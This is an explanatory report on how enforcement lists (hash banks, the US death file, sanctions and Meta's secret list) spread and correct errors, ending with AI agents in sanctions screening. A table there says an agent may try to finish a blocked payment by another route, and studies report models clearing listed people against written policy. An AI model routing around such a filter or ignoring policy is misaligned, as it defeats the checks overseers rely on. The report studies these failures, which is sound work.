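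Word lists have a clearer advantage over classifiers when someone challenges a decision. A developer can look up which word caused a match, count what else it blocks, and delete it if it does more harm than good. A classifier's score depends on the whole text, so the developer may not be able to give a single reason for it. In a two-stage filter, the developer can name the words that sent a document to the classifier, but can't fully explain why the classifier rejected it.

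People affected by a word list benefit from this only if the developer tells them. A block on a single name would be easy to explain, but Turley told 404 Media that he did not know why ChatGPT produced an error when someone mentioned him.

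## How does a wrong entry spread, and who has to correct it?

A wrong entry causes a new mistake every time something matches it, at every enforcer that holds a copy of the list. Suppose 40 websites use the same list of hashes, and someone accidentally adds the hash of a harmless photograph. If five people upload the photograph to each site, the sites remove 200 posts because of that one entry. If one uploader complains and gets her post back, the other 199 stay down, and a second site will still remove the photograph if she posts it there.

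Correcting the entry everywhere takes several steps, and no single organisation can carry out all of them.

| Step | Who can take it | What is still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one match | The enforcer | The next match to the same entry |
| Stop acting on the entry | The enforcer | Matches at every other enforcer |
| Delete the entry from the list | The list keeper | Copies that nobody has updated |
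| Update the copies | Each enforcer | Posts already removed and accounts already closed |
| Undo the past actions | Each enforcer | Losses that nobody can reverse, such as a missed job |

Complaint procedures usually end when the site closes the case. The user then has no reason to write again, and the list keeper may never hear of the complaint. GIFCT's members can leave feedback on one another's hashes, though they seldom do. A complaint can also end too early when the same company keeps and enforces the list.

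### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a comment with a cartoon that imitated the national police crest. The cartoon showed three officers beating and kicking a figure on the ground, with the motto "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). Meta removed the comment 16 months later, when it had been viewed three times.

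The Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review its moderation, issues rulings on individual posts that bind the company. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon in a Media Matching Service bank for criminal organisations. These banks are Meta's internal lists of hashes, and its software can search existing posts as well as new uploads for matches. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters such a bank, so either both made the same mistake or the safeguard did not work.

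The user appealed and lost. Meta now decided that the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence, rather than its rule on dangerous organisations. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, warned in its comment on the case that moderators may judge a post more harshly if they know it matches an entry in a bank.

Meta had removed the same cartoon from many other posts, and 215 people appealed. Of those, 210 (98%) won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank and Meta's software kept removing it. The Colombian user was presumably one of the five who lost. People who won had no removal left to appeal to the Board, so the wrong entry came to light only because Meta also wrongly rejected an appeal.

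Meta's systems had alerted its engineers to the number of removals and successful appeals at about the time Meta removed the comment, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board asked about the case a month later. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the team responsible for the entry. Meta then restored the remaining posts and lifted the penalties it had imposed on the users' accounts. It gave the Board the total number of removals but would not let the Board publish the figure, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

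The Board made three recommendations and set a test for each. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which it last updated in June 2023.

| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess entries with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal | Meta tells the Board which rates trigger a review, and confirms publicly that the process covers every bank of forbidden content | Accepted in part; some teams already did this and others were still building the tools |
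| Limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it | Meta sets a target and gives the Board a year's data on its progress | Time limits will differ between banks; Meta will aim to share them with the Board |
| Publish the error rates of the banks for each content policy | The figures appear in Meta's regular enforcement report | Declined |

One tool that Meta described, an "appeals circuit breaker", stops enforcement of an entry after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals against it. Enforcement stays off until someone has reviewed the entry again. For some established banks, staff remove heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. Reviewers can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects it from future removal, much as a financial institution's record of cleared customers protects someone whose name resembles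 a listed one.

Meta said it would not publish error rates for the banks because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. That is a good reason not to treat a bank's error rate as the error rate of the whole system, but in this case the later step, the appeal, corrected 210 posts without correcting the entry. The Board pointed out that without figures for each policy, nobody can tell where matching works well or poorly.

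### Counting appeals by entry

The cartoon case suggests that an enforcer can find wrong entries with little extra work. It already has to decide appeals, and if it also records which entry each one concerns, it can identify the entries that need another look by their unusually high rate of successful appeals.

A few successful appeals can be enough to show that an entry is probably wrong. Suppose that one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and that appeals succeed 95% of the time when the entry is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. Each success then multiplies the odds that the entry is wrong, initially 1 to 999, by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%). The probability that the entry is wrong is 46% after three successes in a row, 89% after four, and nearly 99% after five. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers judge each appeal independently, but Meta had 210 successes,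 far more than the five in this example.

The average success rate of appeals across the whole bank would hide the problem. If users had brought 100,000 other appeals against matches in the same bank and 10% had succeeded, the appeals over the cartoon would have raised the rate only to 10.2%.

An entry may be correct despite a high rate, because users may be winning on the basis of context, like the archive with the ISIL film. A high rate is therefore a reason for a person to review the entry, and perhaps to suspend automatic removal during the review, but not to delete the entry automatically.

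Appeals also miss many mistakes. If one user in 50 appeals and a wrong entry removes 20 posts, there will probably be no appeal. People cannot appeal against a decision they do not know about, so appeals could never have found the harmless words on the C4 blocklist. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked Meta to tell users when a match had caused a removal, and to let them appeal against the entry as well as the removal.

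Sharing a list makes the signal from appeals even weaker. If the 215 appeals had gone to 100 companies, each would have seen about two and had little reason to suspect the entry. The list keeper could see the pattern only if the companies passed on their results.

When an entry is about one person, usually only that person can appeal against it. The list keeper can group such entries by source, such as the agency that nominated them or the batch in which they arrived. If several appeals against entries in one batch succeed, the keeper has reason to check the rest of that batch.

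### Living people in the death records

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) assigns the numbers that American banks, employers and government agencies use to identify people. When its staff enter a date of death in someone's record, software also adds the person to the Death Master File. That file held more than 142 million records in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* reported that about 230 companies and agencies had access to the version the government sells, including several banks and the three large credit bureaus. They receive weekly and monthly updates.

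Enforcers have had good reason to trust the file. The SSA found 12,504 mistakes among the 5.6 million deaths it recorded in 2025, or 0.22%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). But a single mistake reaches everyone who uses the file. Richard VanMetter, a retired physicist, learned he was listed as dead when his credit card failed on a $6 purchase in February 2025. The government had stopped his retirement payments and health insurance, and he was still trying to recover his pension months later, according to The Hill's *How Trump’s living ‘dead’ immigrants can fight for their rights* (2025).

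On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, asked the SSA to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. That evening Leland Dudek, the SSA's acting commissioner, agreed to add to the death file the people her department named, and renamed the file the "Ineligible Master File". In an e-mail that the Social Security Administration (2025) later released, he wrote that the agency had no proper mechanism for withdrawing a number and that the "financial lives" of the people on the file would be "terminated".

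Jeremiah Schofield, a senior SSA official, refused to enter the deaths after the agency's lawyers confirmed his view that it would be illegal. His account appears in a whistleblower disclosure that two Democratic senators, Blumenthal and Warren (2026), attached to a letter. According to the disclosure, the agency's chief information officer pressured his staff, and someone in his office entered the deaths instead. The entries gave more than 6,000 people the same date of death, 8 March 2025. Other accounts put the number at 6,100 or 6,300.

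Homeland Security said these people were on the terrorist watchlist or had FBI criminal records. Most entries on that watchlist require only reasonable suspicion, but the SSA's file recorded people as dead on the basis of that suspicion. According to newspaper reporting quoted in the disclosure, the group included a 13-year-old, and staff who checked some of the youngest against the data they normally use found no evidence of crimes.

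Field offices learned of the change when living people came in to ask why they were listed as dead. Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) reported in the Washington Post that dozens had lost access to their livelihoods. Staff had reinstated nearly three dozen by 18 April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). Published reports describe what banks usually do after a death record, such as freezing accounts and cancelling cards, but contain less information about how many of these people's accounts banks closed.

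The SSA removed the death entries in early June 2025. After an ordinary mistake, it corrects its own records and gives the person a letter, which they then have to take to each bank, creditor and medical provider. American Banker reported that the SSA did not appear to be planning to give the immigrants such letters.

Removal from the death file did not fully undo the harm to these people. *Widespread Resurrections Reported But They're Now Economic Zombies Instead* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that the SSA had marked their numbers as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check customers' details. According to a protest letter from Warren, Wyden, Durbin and other senators (2025), a bank that checks such a number learns only that the details do not match the SSA's records. The senators knew of no notice to the people affected and no appeal procedure. The flag may do less damage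 than a recorded death, which a person can disprove by going to an office, but it is harder to contest because the person does not know what to disprove.

### The list of 2.7 million

In late April 2025, Homeland Security sent a second list of people to mark as dead, with 2.7 million names, according to Schofield. He and a colleague checked a random sample of 25. None was dead, and the vast majority were US citizens or permanent residents. The sample was small, but if 12% of the people on the list had been dead, there would have been only about a 4% chance of drawing 25 living people.

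Schofield says he then heard a Homeland Security official explain the plan on a speakerphone. Under the plan he described, people would either leave the country because their lives had become impossible, or go to a Social Security office to prove they were alive, which would lead to their detention. The official did not respond to questions from The Washington Post, which published *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*. If people fear arrest when they complain, few will complain, and the number of complaints will be a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

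The SSA says it never added the 2.7 million. *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in June 2026 its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress the agency had added no living people to the death file since he arrived and had no plans to do so. He took over in May 2025, after the first group was entered, and his answer did not cover the "unverified" flags. In October 2026 the SSA announced that it had corrected nearly 50 million Social Security number records, which *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (Fox Business, 2026) describes as part of a fight against fraud.

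The SSA may still struggle to learn from its corrections. The Inspector General's auditors examined 175 cases from 2020 to 2024 in which the agency had recorded a living beneficiary as dead. In 78 of them, staff had not properly documented why they recorded or removed the death. Without that information, the SSA cannot reliably trace mistakes to a common cause, such as one careless office or one unreliable source of reports, or use one correction to find other wrong entries.

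### How a trusted list acquires a new purpose

The SSA changed the criteria for inclusion in the death file, and the weekly updates sent the resulting entries to everyone who used the file. The file became a tool of immigration enforcement without any bank having to change its software, because banks compared their customers with the file as before and treated a match as a death.

Dudek defended the new name to the Washington Post, saying "death is a state of ineligibility". The White House said removing the financial incentive to stay would encourage people to leave. Whatever the merits of that aim, a false date of death conceals the reason for an entry, so a bank could not consider whether that reason justified closing an account. It could have done so if the SSA had labelled these people as ineligible for benefits at Homeland Security's request.

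It could also have effects the government presumably did not want. For example, lenders sometimes waive the debts of customers who have died. Chi Chi Wu, a consumer lawyer writing in The Hill, asked whether the immigrants' spouses and children could now claim survivors' benefits.

Enforcers could not have seen the weakness that made this possible. A bank can measure how often a list has been right, but it cannot learn from that who is able to change the list. According to The Washington Post, SSA employees had warned in February 2025 that anyone with the right permissions could mark a person as dead without proof. They worried that someone might use this to punish groups of living people.

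Courts can sometimes stop a government from repurposing its records. In June, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) set aside notices by the SSA and Homeland Security that changed how they could use two sets of records. According to The Washington Times (2026), the judge found that the government had violated privacy law by trying to turn a database for checking welfare eligibility into one for checking voters' citizenship. In July the government asked an appeals court to suspend the ruling, arguing in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) that some of the alleged harms came from "the independent decisions of state officials" and so were not its responsibility.

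### Can the list keeper blame the enforcer?

Other list keepers make similar arguments. GIFCT points out that its database cannot remove anything from a member's site, and a credit bureau can say that the bank, not the bureau, refused the loan. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected the credit bureau's argument in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (C-634/21).

A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but would not disclose the particular factors or their weights. The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant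 effects on them.

If only the bank had counted as making a decision, it would have had to explain a score it did not understand, and SCHUFA, which did understand the score, would not have had to explain it to the applicant. The Court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

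Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to contest the decision and to have a human review it.

Many reference lists have the same gap, because enforcers seldom know the evidence behind an entry. Enforcers can also rely more heavily on a list than lenders do on a credit score, since a bank may disregard a poor score but not a sanctions listing that binds it. If responsibility follows influence, the list keeper should have to explain the entry and hear objections to it.

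The main argument against extending the ruling comes from the text of Article 22. SCHUFA's software calculated the score, whereas people decide most entries on sanctions lists and lists of child abuse images. A decision that a person genuinely made is not "based solely on automated processing", even if others act on it automatically. The article also concerns decisions about people, but a hash describes a file. Government lists raise further obstacles, because a law may authorise an automated decision and the GDPR does not cover national security or most police work. It also does not ordinarily bind a foreign government office such as OFAC.

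The ruling therefore fits best where software creates the entries. If a fraud-prevention company automatically listed bank customers whose transactions looked suspicious, and banks almost always turned those customers away, the company would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. For lists that people compile, the Court's reasoning about the gap is still persuasive, but legislators would have to write a rule to cover them. An enforcer that blocks people automatically after a match may be making an automated decision, even if a person approved the entry.

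The GDPR also lets anyone whose personal data are wrong demand a correction, whether or not a machine made the decision. Under Article 19, the organisation that makes the correction must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. On the day of the score ruling, the Court also held that credit bureaus may not keep information about a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register from which they copied it (C-26/22 and C-64/22). German law required the register to delete the information after six months, but SCHUFA had been keeping it for three years.

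These rules help corrections get from the list keeper to the enforcers, but they help less in the other direction. Under Article 19, a bank that finds a mistake and corrects its own copy must tell those it passed the data to, but it need not tell the source.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

A user whose upload is removed after a match has separate rights under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024. The hosting service must normally give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. In it, the service must identify the law or rule behind the removal and disclose whether it used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. It does not have to name the list or the entry, so the user may learn that software was involved but not that another company supplied the hash.

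The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and must reverse a wrong removal without undue delay. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from running a complaints system, but they must still give reasons.

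Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse their decisions, and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. These figures could show that a platform makes many mistakes, but platforms do not have to report which entries cause them, so a platform could meet all these duties and still have a wrong entry, such as the Colombian cartoon, in its bank.

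The Act does not expressly require a platform that restores a post to correct the entry or inform an outside list keeper. But it requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently and with regard to users' rights, and a platform would be hard to call diligent if it kept removing an image after upholding 210 appeals about it. Ofcom is more explicit in its rules for intimate images, where it expects a platform that has found a hash to be wrong to seek its removal.

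## How much of a list needs to be secret?

A list keeper can publish some information about a list and withhold the rest. It has to decide separately about five things:

- the inclusion criteria
- the entries
- the reasons for each entry
- the fact that something has matched
- error statistics, such as how many entries were wrong or how many appeals succeeded

| | Criteria | Entries | Reasons for an entry | Fact of a match | Error statistics |
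|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US SDN List | Public | Public | Usually a press release; unclassified sources on request | The bank tells OFAC; a listed party can look itself up | OFAC does not publish how many petitions succeed |
| US terrorist watchlist | Partly public | Secret | A summary for some people on the No Fly List | The government confirms only No Fly listings, after a complaint | Occasional figures from GAO |
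| Terrorist content hashes (GIFCT) | Public | Members only | Members see labels | Depends on the platform and local law | Feedback on hashes, but not successful appeals |
| Child abuse hashes | Public | Participating companies only | Not in the hash itself | Depends on the platform and local law | One full audit of NCMEC's list; no regular rate of false matches |
| AI blocklists | Rarely public | Rarely public | Rarely public | Users see a refusal; writers of deleted training pages see nothing | Mostly in research papers |

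Error statistics are scarce even for the SDN List, whose entries are all public.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

List keepers often argue that publishing entries would help people evade the list. How much it helps depends on how easily people can change what the software checks. A man on the SDN List knows he is on it, but he can't easily change the identity his bank checks, and the money it has already frozen stays frozen. An abuse image is much easier to alter. Someone who had the list of hashes and the software that computes them could keep editing a picture until it no longer matched, and only then upload it.

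Sanctions lists show that some lists can work when everyone can read them, but not that all lists can. Sanctions lists also have to be public because businesses without screening software must obey them too. A chatbot's blocklist falls between lists that must be public and lists that need secrecy. Users can discover a blocked name by trial and error, as they did with "David Mayer", so hiding the name gives little protection against a determined user.

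The risk of evasion is a weaker reason to withhold error statistics than to withhold the list itself. A terrorist group might learn which language to use from a figure showing that software misses most matches in that language, but it would learn very little from the number of successful appeals.

Protecting sources mainly requires keeping the reasons for an entry secret. If only three people attended a meeting, a summary that mentions it could expose the informant. Sometimes the entry alone could expose them, because only one person knew enough to report the suspect. But the criteria for listing and the overall error rate do not identify anyone. Source protection also matters less for most hash lists, where the evidence is the picture itself.

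Harm to victims is a strong reason to hide some entries. If the IWF published its list of web addresses, it would give people a directory of child abuse material. A detailed reason for an entry could also identify the child. These risks don't apply to the criteria and statistics. NCMEC, for example, could publish the result of its audit without exposing any images.

Some list keepers also fear pressure from governments. BSR, the consultancy that assessed GIFCT, also assessed Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme for sharing warning signs of child exploitation. It cautioned that openness might lead governments to coerce the coalition or its members into handing over users' information. But secrecy has a similar risk, because a government can more easily get an entry added if outsiders can't see it. Just Security asked whether Facebook considered itself bound by Israel's designation of six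 human rights groups as terrorist organisations. If Facebook had published its list, anyone could have checked whether the groups were on it.

BSR also noted that openness could expose companies to legal scrutiny and discourage them from taking part. Lower participation would harm a voluntary programme, but a user who has wrongly lost an account may need that legal scrutiny.

### Meta's secret list

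Meta bans the people and groups on its list of dangerous organisations and individuals from Facebook and Instagram, and restricts what everyone else may say about them. Governments generally disclose whom they have designated as terrorists, but Meta does not disclose who is on its list, as the Oversight Board pointed out in *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025).

In October 2021, The Intercept's *Revealed* published a leaked copy with more than 4,000 entries. Nearly 1,000 cited the US government's public list of Specially Designated Global Terrorists as their source, and many of these repeated passport and phone numbers from it.

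The list then had three tiers. Users could not praise anyone in the top tier, even for something nonviolent. They could say that such a person was not a threat, but not that they "stand behind" someone they thought Facebook had listed by mistake. The rules therefore limited how people could publicly defend a wrongly listed party.

Once the list was public, outsiders could question particular entries. The Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company appeared as a terrorist organisation, apparently because Facebook had copied US sanctions that served a different purpose. The list also included a 14-year-old child soldier from Kashmir who had died. Two anti-capitalist media organisations, Crimethinc and It's Going Down, appeared as "armed militias". Both denied the description, and Facebook did not explain it.

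The leak also helped people compare the rules with how moderators applied them. Some Oromo users in Ethiopia said they could not even mention the Oromo Liberation Army, according to Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021). The leaked list put the group in a category of organizations whose nonviolent actions users were allowed to praise. If these accounts are right, Facebook was removing more than its rules required, and users could now cite the rules to argue this.

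Publishing the entries would not have prevented every mistake. In May 2021, Facebook deleted Palestinians' posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque because staff had apparently confused the mosque with a listed group with "Al-Aqsa" in its name. This false match would have been just as easy to make with a public list.

Facebook's policy director for counterterrorism, Brian Fishman, defended keeping the list secret by citing security, legal risk and groups that try to get around the rules. Another Meta official, David Tessler, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company also had to protect its employees, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Facebook did not give The Intercept details of any specific threat to its staff.

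The argument about evasion has some merit, because a published list would show a banned network which of its front organisations Meta had not yet found. But a group that is already on Facebook learns of its ban when its page disappears. Meta also states publicly that its top tier includes everyone on two US government terrorist lists. The names that remain secret are therefore mostly the ones Meta chose itself, which users cannot look up anywhere else.

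Before the leak, in a 2021 case about a Nazi quotation, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook publish the whole list, or at least some examples. Facebook declined to publish the list. Meta's public policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, now gives examples of acceptable posts that mention al-Shabab, Al Qaeda and the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik. Few users would have been unsure about any of these.

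In 2023, Meta loosened its rules on discussing listed parties. It acknowledged internally that the earlier rules had led it to remove more speech than it intended (The Intercept, 2023).

In March 2024, the Board made a smaller request, that Meta publish the number of entries in each tier and how many it had added and removed in the past year. Meta refused in its reply to the Board's opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr" (*PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*), arguing that without the full list these figures could mislead people and would be "data without meaning". But Meta could have published an explanation with the figures. The totals would hardly help a banned group, and the number of removals would show whether Meta was clearing out old entries.

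Meta agreed to describe its listing procedure in more detail and to audit existing entries. It will consider removing a listed party only if the party is not on any of three US government lists, is no longer involved in violence or hate, and is not a symbol of either. SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, objected that tying removal to US politics was biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers. The first condition also means that Meta will not remove an entry it copied by mistake from one of those lists until the US government removes it.

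### The hidden exception for Syria's president

After the leak, the digital rights group EFF worried about people who need to discuss listed groups that play major roles in their governments. This became a practical problem in Syria in late 2024, when two Facebook users posted speeches by leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the armed group that was about to overthrow the Assad government. Meta removed both posts within minutes and penalised the users' accounts.

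HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's interim president in early 2025. That February, Meta told its moderators to allow posts that shared his official communications, but did not tell users. The exception became public only when the Oversight Board announced its review of the two removals.

In October 2025 the Board ordered Meta to restore both posts. The posts had broken Meta's rules, but a majority of the Board considered them newsworthy because Syrians needed information about the fighting. The Board also objected to the unpublished guidance, since users could not follow a rule they did not know about. It found that moderators had a list of 12 kinds of permitted discussion, including elections, ceasefires and satire, while the public policy named only three.

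The risk of evasion is a poor reason to keep permissions like these secret. People who have never heard of an exception may stay silent about their own president, even though Meta may worry that others will exploit it.

The Board had also asked Meta in April 2024 to link its policy to the two public US terrorist lists, and Meta agreed that June. In its status report for the second half of 2025, Meta still described the change as "in progress" and said it planned to combine it with other updates. There was no security reason for the delay, because both lists were already public.

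### Showing different people different parts

BSR suggested that the Tech Coalition publish some information about Lantern and share the rest only with selected groups. BSR recommended reporting how many signals in the database were "unsubstantiated", how many accounts companies had removed by mistake, and what governments had asked for and received. It left open which of these figures should be public.

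For a list of abuse-related web addresses, for example, the public could see the criteria and error figures, while auditors could examine the addresses and the reasons for listing them. The audit of NCMEC's hashes and the retired judge's inspections at the IWF already give outsiders this kind of access. A website owner could learn that their site was listed and which page caused it, but not see the other entries.

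Auditors can find only some mistakes. They might confirm that a file supports an accusation that the listed party could have told them was false. The list keeper may also choose its own auditor. In 2025, participants in a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative argued that oversight should be independent and include researchers, human rights bodies and people from affected communities. They also wanted reports to go beyond totals and explain how list keepers handle errors and decide whether to accept government requests.

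BSR cited GIFCT as a model and said its consultations, explanatory video and detailed reports had won stakeholders' trust. But GIFCT's reports still omit figures for wrongful removals, so that trust is not based on them.

The Global Network Initiative's participants also suggested preventing companies from downloading a whole database. A company could instead send each hash to the list keeper to check for a match. This would reduce the damage from a leak, and corrections would take effect everywhere at once because there would be no old copies to update. But the list keeper would receive a hash of every picture the company checked, including innocent ones.

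These choices become more important as more kinds of organisation contribute. Some financial institutions are exploring ways to share warning signs of fraud or child exploitation with technology companies. Participants in the Global Network Initiative noted that many of these industries have less experience protecting human rights in this kind of work. They also worried that companies would gradually reuse signals for purposes that are harder to justify than the original one.

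### Checking a list without seeing it

Cryptography can give the public some assurance about a list that has to stay secret. In private hash matching, a service compares a user's pictures with a secret list without revealing the list to the user or the unmatched pictures to the service. Apple's abandoned plan for iCloud photographs would have worked this way. Critics of the plan feared, among other things, that a government could get pictures of protests or political symbols added to the list.

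Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks for such systems. In the most important one, outside groups certify that they have approved the list. A simplified version with three child-protection groups shows the principle, although the actual protocols are more elaborate:

1. The service shows the groups its list of hashes, *L*. Each group compares the hashes with those of images it has verified itself.
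2. The service picks a long random number, *r*, and publishes *c* = *H*(*L*, *r*), where *H* is a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can work out the list from *c*, but changing even one entry would change *c*.
3. The service gives *r* to the groups, which recompute *c* to make sure that it belongs to the list they saw.
4. Each group that approves the list signs *c* with a digital key that only it holds.
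5. The user's phone checks the three signatures and refuses to use the list if one is missing.
6. The service proves to the phone that the hidden list it is using is the one behind *c*. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

If the service later added a photograph of a protest, *c* would change and the old signatures would no longer be valid. The phone would reject the new list until all three groups had signed it. Requiring similar outside approval would have made the Social Security death file harder to repurpose.

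The second check lets the service prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. One way is to sort the hashes like words in a dictionary. If "cattle" comes right after "castle", then "cat" is missing. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the picture's hash would fall between two neighbouring entries, without revealing either entry.

The service could not safely offer this proof for every picture, because someone with an abuse image could use it to learn whether the image was on the list. Also, people can ask only about pictures that occur to them. A newspaper might check its famous photograph of a protest, but nobody would check a stranger's holiday snapshots.

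The third check makes sure that users eventually learn of false matches, which the signatures cannot prevent. Delaying the notice makes sense, because an immediate one would let people test altered pictures until one did not match.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and compatible with existing private matching systems. They also published code for Apple's proposed system in CITP's *public-verification* (2021), which its developers last changed in December 2022.

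None of these checks can prove what an image shows. A signature proves that a group approved a hash, but not that anyone there examined the image carefully or judged the person's age correctly. If all three groups had relied on the same mistaken police report, the wrong entry would carry three valid signatures. A government could also pressure the groups instead of the service, although it would have to persuade all three. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. Someone still has to look at the images, and the public has to decide whether to trust the groups that do this.

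## What changes when an AI agent enforces the list?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with tools. Ordinary screening software only reports how similar two names are, for example 82%. An agent can also open the customer's file, search a company register, release the payment or close the account.

### Three ways to use an agent

Yunus Hasan, the bank customer whose name resembles that of the listed Yusuf Hasan, could encounter an agent in three ways. The bank's usual software might flag him and pass the alert to an agent, which checks his date of birth and clears him. The bank might instead give an agent the list and tell it to stop payments to anyone on it, with no other software involved. Or Hasan might be selling furniture to a company whose purchasing agent tries to pay him, and a filter in the payment system could check his name before any money moves, as the filter in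 ChatGPT checked the model's answers.

| Arrangement | What finds the match | What the agent decides | A typical mistake by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent investigates alerts | Ordinary software | Whether to clear the alert or pass it to a person | It clears a true match and gives a convincing reason |
| The agent does the matching | The agent | Whether there is a match, and what to do about it | It overlooks an entry, so there is no alert for anyone to review |
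| A filter checks the agent's actions | Ordinary software outside the agent | Nothing about the match | It tries to complete a blocked payment by another route |

The filter is the most predictable of these, because the agent cannot override a match. But it protects only the tools it covers, and it produces as many false matches as any other name-matching software. It may also be the only check. The law firm Cahill (2026) points out that an autonomous agent's workflow lacks the points where a person would traditionally vet the other party to a transaction.

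### The Federal Reserve study

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested whether language models compare names better than conventional software does. The two researchers work at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank's governing body. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four others:

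- an identical copy
- an unrelated name or address
- a variant that should match, such as "Havin Bank Ltd" for "Havin Bank Limited"
- a similar one that should not match, such as "Haven Banking Co."

OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write the variants, and the researchers checked them. Eight other models then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. These were a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, all from 2025 or earlier. The researchers compared the models with several conventional methods, including edit distance. The best conventional method first standardised common abbreviations and then chose between several ways of measuring similarity.

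| | Best conventional method | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | Baseline | 92% fewer | 80% fewer |
| True matches found | Baseline | 11% more | 11% more |
| Time for 400 comparisons | About 0.007 seconds (average of the conventional methods) | 180 seconds | 135 seconds |

The accuracy figures are averages over thresholds from 80 to 95. The 11% is a relative gain, so if the conventional method found 80 of 100 true matches, the models would find about 89.

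At 0.45 seconds per comparison, a larger model would need 75 minutes to check one name against 10,000 entries one by one. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest a cascade, in which conventional software settles the easy cases and sends only the doubtful ones to a model. This cut the larger models' running time by 45%, and by more with the fastest model, while losing almost no accuracy. The study does not report monetary costs or estimate how much staff time the fewer false matches would save.

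The test left out people's names, which cause many of the hardest problems, and it covered ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet. Half of its pairs were true matches, which are extremely rare in real screening, so the results do not show what share of a bank's alerts would be right.

The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed the results. This makes a model easier to set up but removes a way to correct its errors. Lowering the threshold would not catch a true match that the model had scored at 5.

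### Applying a written policy

Clearing an alert requires comparing two names and applying the bank's policy on which differences count. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three models on this task in November 2026. Huyut works for a Turkish bank but used no bank data. He invented 12,200 customer records, including 1,200 for people on the British or EU sanctions lists, often with their names in Turkish spelling. Conventional software raised the alerts. Each model then read a 291-word policy, the customer's record and the list entry, and either cleared the alert or escalated it to a human investigator.

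The policy allowed a model to clear an alert only if the date of birth conflicted with every date on the entry or the name was really a different one. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. For comparison, Huyut wrote a simple program that applied the date rule and escalated all other alerts.

| | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097) | Unlisted customers escalated (of 1,653) |
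|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 |

The models saved a lot of work because they could judge whether names matched. The date rule escalated anyone with the same birthday as a listed person and a vaguely similar surname, whereas Gemma cleared almost all of these people. But each model let through about 2% of the listed people.

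Before the experiment, Huyut set a safety test that a model would pass if its miss rate was at most two percentage points above the date rule's. All three models passed, but only because of a mistake in the data. His program was supposed to give some listed people birth dates with small discrepancies, but it gave them dates that conflicted with the list, so the date rule appeared to miss 20 people. Without those cases, which the table leaves out, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed.

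The models made different mistakes. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. Gemma often mistook a typing error or a change of word order for a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly found that the name and date were compatible and then cleared the alert anyway.

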